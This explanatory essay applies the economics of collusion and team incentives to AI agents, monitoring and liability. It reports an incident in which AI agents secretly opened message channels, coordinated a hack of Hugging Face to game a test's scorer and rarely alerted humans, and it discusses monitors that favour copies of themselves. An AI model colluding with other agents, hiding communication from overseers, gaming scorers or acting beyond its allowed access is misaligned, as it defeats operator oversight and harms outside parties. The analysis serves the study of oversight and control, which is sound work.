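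The principal can also hire external auditors. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but never collude, and the best contract may send external auditors at random. As with inspections of subordinates, checking a fraction of the internal auditor's clean reports is enough if the auditor would lose much more from exposure than it would gain from the bribe. This remedy works only if the external auditors are honest, which Kofman and Lawarrée assume.

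When any auditor might be corrupt, a principal can use two to check each other. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) let the principal punish an auditor whose report the other disproves and reward the one who told the truth. Suppose the subordinate has 10 to spend on bribes and offers each auditor 5 to lie, while the punishment and the reward are both 6. If the other auditor is honest, an auditor gets 5 − 6 = −1 for lying and 0 for telling the truth. If the other lies, the auditor gets 5 for lying and 6 for telling the truth. Each auditor therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever the other does. But the auditors must not be able to communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if they face the same choice repeatedly.

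Tirole's theory also explains why organizations rotate supervisors. Long relationships help people enforce secret bargains, so a principal may prefer to hire consultants or move civil servants between posts rather than keep the same supervisor for years. Rotation works only if collusion depends on a relationship that takes time to build.

Separating duties can help even when no evidence is conclusive. Baliga quotes a 1959 study of a factory where the solution in some vats was about three times the proper strength, although the chemists who sampled it daily reported that it met the standard. To deal with such cases, Baliga has the principal ask the supervisor and the subordinate separately about the subordinate's cost. With the numbers above, the principal pays the subordinate 20 and the supervisor 8 if both report a low cost. If both report no evidence of a low cost, the principal pays the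 subordinate 30 and the supervisor nothing. If their reports disagree, the principal pays neither of them.

If the two hid a low cost together, the subordinate would have to spend its whole gain of 10 to make up for the supervisor's loss of 8. If they invented a low cost, the supervisor would have to use a gain of 8 to compensate an efficient subordinate for losing 10. Neither plan is worthwhile as long as side payments are wasteful. Baliga suggests that collusion may be even harder when more people share the information.

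A supervisor may also agree in advance not to check the agent's work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. With AI agents, a record of what the reviewer opened would show that it hadn't looked.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents organized itself without its operator's permission. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later studied the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,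 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Between July 8 and July 13, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to mislead the test's automated scorer and hoped to find information about it there. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

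Some of these agents took on the role of orchestrator, which nobody had assigned. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often handed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

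The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources, such as naming an owner and letting others object to a plan, but the rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown before taking over the job of an agent that had stopped responding, and went ahead only when no other agent objected. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then carried it out.

Some agents put their own tasks at risk for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could end their runs, sometimes pressing those that hesitated. One agent agreed even though it had a very large budget left, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment canceled its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high.

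Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had suggested it complied. None alerted a human. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Those agents mostly thought that reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it.

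The investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI requested it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators concentrated on the last week and did not examine earlier incidents in training or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. They spent six days at the company, used data it supplied and allowed it to remove confidential details. They could not run the internal model. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Real outside auditors may therefore be less independent than those in Kofman and Lawarrée's model, even if nobody bribes them.

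### Cooperation without payment

Tirole states that coalitions need hidden transfers to form. The incident casts doubt on whether this premise holds for AI agents, because the agents gave away discoveries without asking for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues also saw no sign of free-riding, which economists would expect when everyone can use work that only some have to do. The incident is not a direct test of Tirole's theory, however, because the agents were peers and none officially supervised another.

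An economist could reply that the agents did compensate one another, with favors. An agent that shared a discovery could also use what others had found, and appeals to keep a promise were a mild form of enforcement. Exchanging favors may explain much of the sharing, but it does not explain why some agents risked ending their own runs, since they could not collect a favor once their runs had ended.

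Very little concern for others is enough to explain such a choice. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to a peer's success compared with its own. Suppose an experiment costs the agent a 3% chance of passing and gives each of 300 peers an extra 1% chance. The agent will volunteer if

*w* × 300 × 1% > 3%,

or if *w* is more than 0.01.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor. If one subordinate would lose 10 from a damaging report, a monitor with a *w* of 0.8 needs a reward of 8 to file it, just like the supervisor who could take a bribe. But if 1,000 agents would lose 10 each, even a monitor with a *w* of 0.01 needs a reward of 100. The agents don't have to collect a bribe or agree on who pays it.

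Raising the reward for honest reports may therefore fail to break such cooperation. The operator doesn't know how strong the monitor's concern is, and a monitor with fixed weights may not respond to a promised reward at all. Making side payments harder doesn't help if there aren't any. The operator is more likely to succeed by changing the monitor's training or instructions. Since a few agents considered alerting someone, an easy first step may be to make reporting part of every agent's task and provide a direct way to reach a person. The incident doesn't show how many agents would use it.

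Several of the other remedies also look weaker for AI agents. Rotation is supposed to break up long relationships, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined it quickly. Baliga suggests that larger groups find it harder to collude, yet these agents achieved more together because many could work on different parts of a problem. Using two auditors requires keeping them apart, which OpenAI had tried and failed to do with its agents. Two auditors that are copies of one model will also tend to make the same choice when they see the same evidence, so they may rarely contradict each other and trigger the penalty for lying.

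### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI's technical report traces the behavior partly to training. The company trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was unavailable, and the training reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing off-limits data, rose sharply.

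The agents also shared an obstacle. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, many of which may be impossible, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help.

Helping peers seems to have been a less common motive for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Almost all (97) wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications carefully.

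Some agents may have followed the others' example, much as cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These explanations are compatible. The obstacle best explains which agents looked for help, and training explains why they organized so readily once they found one another. Concern for peers best explains why some took risks for the group. If this is right, removing impossible tasks would prevent many such incidents, but the agents would still tend to cooperate when they met another obstacle. A developer could test this by giving solvable and unsolvable tasks to two versions of a model, only one of which had learned to use the collaboration tool.

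### How much one incident shows

The incident happened in unusual conditions, with safeguards off, very large budgets and a model not intended for release. OpenAI argues that its products behave differently. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from Codex, its coding product, could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test by more than 99%. Codex can also have another model review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

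These are good reasons not to use the incident to estimate how often agents collude in ordinary work. However, the first experiment measured break-ins, which agents can attempt with or without cooperating. The second applied a reviewer to old records, so the agents could not adapt to it. A large reduction may also leave a serious risk when agents share their discoveries, because one percent of 700 agents is still 7, and a single agent started the main message board.

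The cooperation began in May with a missing file rather than a hacking test. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Missing files are common, so agents could face a similar obstacle in a company's normal operations.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI for treating the incident as mostly prosaic and publishing almost none of the models' reasoning. Without that reasoning, it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the agents in May and July cooperated for the same reasons. The evidence shows that unplanned cooperation can arise in more than one setting, but not how common it is.

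### Monitors that share an origin with the agents they watch

An operator that runs thousands of agents on one model may find it convenient to have copies of that model monitor them. The investigation of the incident illustrates a possible problem. The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, although some of the records came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. These readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct seem more excusable. The investigators did not catch the readers lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

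This does not show that shared origin caused the bias. Most of the records came from the internal model, which had the same developer but was not a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also did not compare the results with those from another developer's model, which might have adopted the agents' viewpoint just as readily. Codex's reviewer is probably one of OpenAI's own models. If so, its results suggest that a model can recognize dangerous actions by agents from the same developer.

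A monitor that is a copy of the agents it monitors probably shares their blind spots, along with any tendency to help other agents that they learned in training. A monitor from another developer is less likely to share these flaws, but it may understand the records less well. It may also have learned to help other agents, so a different origin doesn't guarantee that it is incorruptible like the outsider in the economic model.

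The choice between a copy of the monitored model and a different model depends on how much misconduct each recognizes and how much of that it reports. Suppose a copy recognizes 90% of cases but reports only 60% of those, while a different model recognizes 70% and reports 95% of those. The copy then reports 54% of all cases and the different model about 67%. If the copy reported 80% of the cases it recognized, it would report 72% of all cases and be the better monitor.

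An operator can test for favoritism by planting examples of misconduct by two models, A and B, and having each model review all of them. Suppose A reports 60% of A's misconduct and 80% of B's. A may be protecting its copies, or A's misconduct may be harder to recognize. If B reports both kinds equally often, it is more likely that A is favoring its copies or failing to notice the kinds of misconduct they commit. To tell which, the operator can hide which model produced each example and ask A specific questions about what happened. If A recognizes the misconduct when asked but omits it from its ordinary reports, the problem is in its reporting.

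An operator that has not run such tests can use copies for most of the monitoring and send a random sample of the records to a model from another developer. This resembles Kofman and Lawarrée's random external audits, but its purpose is to find what the copies missed or left out, because the risk of exposure may not change how the copies behave. The agents should be able to send messages to either monitor only through the records, and even those may contain text meant to persuade the monitor.

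An ordinary program is usually a better choice than an AI monitor when it can do the check. Tirole predicted that organizations threatened by collusion would rely more on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion to abuse. A program that compares an agent's network connections with a list of permitted ones has no discretion and no concern for the agent's success. It can still fail if the agents gain control of the machine it runs on, so the operator should run it on a machine they can't access.

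## Who answers when a group of agents fails

Even good monitoring misses some failures. Someone then has to find the cause, prevent a repeat and compensate anyone harmed. If a group did the work, each member's share of the responsibility can be too small to give them enough reason to be careful.

### Why a team that shares everything works too little

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström studied people who produce something together when nobody can see who contributed what. Suppose a team has ten members, its output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs a member *e*²/2. Another unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs the member *e*, so the best effort is 1. The team's surplus is then

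10 × (1 − 1²/2) = 5.

If the members share the output equally, each receives only a tenth of what their own extra effort adds. Each therefore stops at an effort of 0.1, and the surplus falls to

10 × (0.1 − 0.1²/2) = 0.95.

Unequal shares don't solve the problem, because a member works fully only if they receive the whole of any change in output, and ten people can't all receive the whole of the same change.

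Replacing fixed shares with sudden penalties also fails, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose one member of a ten-person team slacks slightly, which lowers output by 0.01 and saves that member about 0.01 in effort. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter slacking the team has to cut everyone's pay by at least 0.01, or 0.1 in total. But the team pays out everything it produces, so total pay can fall only by 0.01.

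Holmström's remedy is an outside party who takes the difference between the group's output and what its members are paid. Suppose an outsider pays each member 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. If the others work, a member who also works gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while one who slacks gets nothing. Each member then has a reason to work, and the outsider keeps 1. Holmström suggested that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the people who do the work.

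The weakness is that the outsider profits when the team fails, as the economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984. The outsider could secretly pay one member 0.5 to do nothing. Output would fall to 9, and the other nine members would get nothing for their work. The bribed member would be better off, and the outsider would keep 8.5 instead of 1.

Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes do without an outsider. It can use what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low.

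Sub-agents that work for one operator don't fit the theorem well. They don't dislike effort, and the operator can record what each of them did. A developer can also give all ten agents full credit for the group's result, because a training score, unlike a team's money, isn't a fixed sum that they have to divide.

Full credit also makes each agent's score depend on the other agents' work. If ten agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in results, nine tenths of the variation in each agent's score comes from the other nine. Training will then sometimes reinforce an agent's bad action because the rest of the group did well. Where possible, developers should score each agent on its own part.

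### What each unit should answer for

Firms limit the problem by holding each unit responsible for a separate result that its own decisions can affect, a practice called responsibility accounting.

| Type of unit | What its manager decides | What the manager answers for | Example among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost center | How to do the work that others order | The cost of that work | A search agent that answers an orchestrator's questions |
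| Profit center | Also what to sell and at what price | Revenue minus cost | A group that chooses which bugs to fix, with credit for accepted fixes and a charge for tokens |
| Investment center | Also how much to invest | Profit compared with the capital used | A group that also decides how many machines to rent |

The table is based on the controllability principle, which says that a unit should answer only for what it controls. Under this principle, an operator should not mark down a search agent because a database was offline, or blame a sub-agent for breaking a rule that the orchestrator left out of its assignment.

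The standard objection to judging managers only on what they control is that they influence many things they don't fully control. A factory manager can't prevent a storm but can keep spare parts, and has less reason to do so if headquarters excuses all storm losses. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, facts outside a manager's control, such as competitors' profits, can also help headquarters judge the manager's work.

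Both points carry over to AI agents. A search agent can't prevent a database outage but can report one, so the operator should judge it by how it responded. The operator should also check whether other agents could reach the database at the time, even though the search agent has no control over their access.

Strict controllability also leaves no one answerable for the whole group's result, because no single agent controls it. An operator can fill this gap by making one agent or person answer for the total. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, study when declaring one person responsible solves a free-rider problem among people.

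After a failure, an operator needs to know which agent caused it and which agent to change, and a court may need to decide which person or company must pay. Each of these three questions can have a different answer.

### Which agent caused the failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, it treats the earliest as the cause. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and step in 184 failed runs from 127 systems built on older models. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases.

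The researchers then had a language model, mainly GPT-4o, try to find the same answers. Reading the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest records, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

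Methods have improved since. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backward from the visible failure. It traces which agents used whose information, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and picks up to four suspects. A model then judges whether correcting each suspect's step would have made the run succeed. The table compares results on the same 184 runs when the model is not given the correct answer to the task. In each column, the 2025 row shows the best result from any of the three original methods.

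| | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best original method, 2025 | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the method. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method, perhaps because its instructions suited GPT-4o better.

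Better records help too. The 2025 records contain what agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete records. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, an AI investigator found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With complete records, those figures rose to 66% and 30%. When the investigator could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the right step in 33% of cases.

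Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *RecordRoute*, but it needs more caution because the failures were artificial. Their trained program found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of a large set of failures, which researchers had made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). On Chen and colleagues' natural failures, the same method found the step only 27.1% of the time. The natural runs were longer, at about 27 steps compared with 6, which makes the right step harder to find. But the program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the task and the words that carried the content, so inserted errors may also have a recognizable form.

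Tracing a failure to its source remains difficult in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. The best of six methods named the right role in 51.1% of cases and the right step in 24.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time.

### When there is no single cause

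Some of these errors may not be errors, because people disagree about the right answer. When two annotators judged the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

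How much annotators disagree depends on the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Their agreement was 0.91 on tasks averaging 29 steps but 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps.

The answer also depends on how a cause is defined. Suppose a search agent invents a figure and a reviewer misses it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition identifies the search agent's mistake as the cause, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run was still recoverable until the reviewer failed to do its job. Their rule resembles responsibility accounting, since it depends on what each agent was supposed to do.

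Sometimes correcting one agent's mistake would not have prevented the failure. In the earlier news list example, five agents each choose ten articles and each include a false one, but the limit for the whole list is two false articles. Correcting any one agent's choice still leaves four, so none of the five mistakes is decisive, and the cause is the way the orchestrator divided the work.

An operator should therefore treat the verdict on one failure as a lead to investigate. Verdicts on many failures are more useful. Suppose one of five agents causes 60 of 100 failures and the others cause 10 each. A method that is right half the time, and otherwise blames one of the other four at random, will blame the worst agent about 35 times and each of the others about 16 times. In the 2025 study, all three methods identified the agent that most often caused failures in the hand-built system. The totals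 become unreliable if the method is biased, for example toward blaming whichever agent writes the most.

### Which agent to change

Blaming an employee can lead to better work because the employee may learn, leave or serve as a warning to others. None of this applies to a sub-agent that exists for one task. Its replacement is usually a copy of the same model and would probably make the same mistake if given the same assignment and context.

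The operator needs to find out what the failing copies have in common. If copies fail at the same step no matter what they have read, the model or its instructions are probably at fault. If they fail only after reading a certain file, the operator should correct the file. If they fail only in one role, the assignment may be unclear or the role may lack a tool.

The best agent to improve may also not be the one that made the error. Suppose search agents make an error in 5% of their reports and a reviewer catches 60% of these, so 2% of reports reach the user with an error. Halving the search agents' error rate would reduce this to 1%, while a reviewer that catches 90% of errors would reduce it to 0.5%. If both changes cost the same, the operator should improve the reviewer, even though the search agents made every error.

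Blaming individual agents matters more when the agents differ. If two suppliers provide the agents, the operator can stop using the supplier whose agents fail more often. If a long-running agent has picked up a bad habit from its own context, as Vaid's agents did when they carried cheating over to a second problem, the operator can replace that agent and keep the model.

### Which person or company must pay

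A party that can't pay for harm has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose an AI agent could cause an accident that costs outsiders $1 million, and a safety check that costs $2,000 would lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%. The check prevents $5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth running. A company that would have to pay the whole $1 million will run it. A company with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so the check saves it only $500 on average, and it will skip the check. An AI agent owns nothing, so liability gives it no reason to run the check.

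The law has long dealt with a similar problem among people. Employers generally must pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Few employees could pay for a serious accident, whereas employers usually have more assets or insurance. Employers also choose, train and supervise employees, so they can prevent many accidents. And if a business has to pay for the harm it causes, it will not expand an activity that does more harm than good.

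The reasons for holding employers liable for what their employees do are stronger for AI agents. If employees had enough money and could bargain freely, it would matter less whom the law made liable, because an employee who bore the risk would demand higher pay for it. But an AI agent can't pay damages or bargain over its pay. Hadfield and Koh ask how the legal boundary of the firm will need to change for AI agents. A company could, for example, limit its liability by running risky agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A law could prevent this by making the parent company liable or requiring the subsidiary to carry insurance.

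The comparison with employers does not settle which company should pay, because an employer both trains and supervises its staff, while AI agents are often trained by one company and supervised by another. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product and decides what the agent may do, and the user gives the agent a task.

### Splitting the bill

Holmström's team problem applies again here, because these parties do pay for their own precautions. Suppose the developer, the deployer and the user could each spend $2,000 on a precaution that prevents $5,000 of harm on average. If a court always splits the damages equally among them, each party saves only $1,667 by taking its precaution, so none of them does.

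Charging each party the full damages would restore their incentives, but three parties would then pay three times the harm in total. The extra money would have to go elsewhere, such as to a public fund, because a victim who received all of it could profit from an accident.

A court can also examine what each party did, which the team in Holmström's model could not do. If it charges the full damages to whoever skipped a reasonable precaution, each party does better by spending the $2,000. The court needs good evidence, including records of the agents' actions, their permissions and any charges for one another's work.

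Responsibility should then follow control:

- The developer answers for faults in the model that appear in many customers' systems, and for misleading claims about its tests.
- The deployer answers for the agents' permissions, the way it divides work among them and its monitoring.
- The user answers for harmful instructions and for ignoring clear warnings.

An injured outsider can't be expected to work out which of these applies, especially when the best automated method tested on long runs identified the step that caused the failure only about a quarter of the time. A practical rule would let the outsider claim the whole amount from the deployer, which chose to use the agents. The deployer could then recover part of it from the developer or the user, under their contracts or by proving they were at fault. A deployer with few assets would need insurance.

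The July 2026 incident shows that it can be much easier to find a responsible company than a responsible agent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and correcting any one of them would probably not have stopped the rest. But one company, OpenAI, had trained the models, run the agents and set the task.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the most direct proposal on developer liability is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and it would leave stronger state laws in place.

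Senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty resembles a fault-based rule, but a regulator would apply it before any accident. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

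Illinois has gone further on audits with a law it adopted in July 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers will have to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

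Neither the SAFE AI Act's liability rule nor the Illinois audit requirement is in force. For now, Americans harmed by AI agents must rely mainly on general law, such as negligence, product liability and contract law.

Audits could make a fault-based liability rule easier to apply, because an auditor can examine a developer's tests at the time, while a court can't easily reconstruct them two years later. But an audit of the developer reveals little about what permissions a deployer gave its agents.

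### The case against strict developer liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. This helps when a court does not know what careful training looks like, because a developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to take precautions that no court could evaluate.

One objection to making the developer pay for every accident is that it doesn't control how others use its model. A deployer would save $2,000 by skipping its own precaution and lose nothing if an accident followed. A developer that sells access to its model can respond by contract, for example by making deployers pay for accidents they could have prevented. A developer that publishes its model's weights may not even know who is using them.

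Strict liability could also prevent useful releases. Suppose a model would produce $10 million in benefits and $3 million in harm, but the developer would earn only $2 million because most of the benefit goes to users. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will not release the model, and society loses a net benefit of $7 million. A fault-based rule would allow the release if the developer took reasonable care, but the victims would then bear some of the harm.

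Strict liability might also leave fewer competitors, since large developers can absorb or insure against claims that would ruin small ones. This objection is weaker, because a company that can't pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful.

These objections are strongest when the harm depends on a deployer's choices, such as letting an agent make payments without approval. They are weaker when the same fault appears in many unrelated systems, because only the developer can then correct it everywhere. A law could reserve strict liability for such faults and judge other cases by who failed to take reasonable care. Courts would have to decide which kind of case they had, often on disputed evidence.

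Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it owns. If an accident causes $1 trillion in losses and the developer is worth $100 billion, the developer pays at most a tenth of them. For harm on that scale, the law has to require precautions before an accident happens, and independent audits are one way to check that developers take them.
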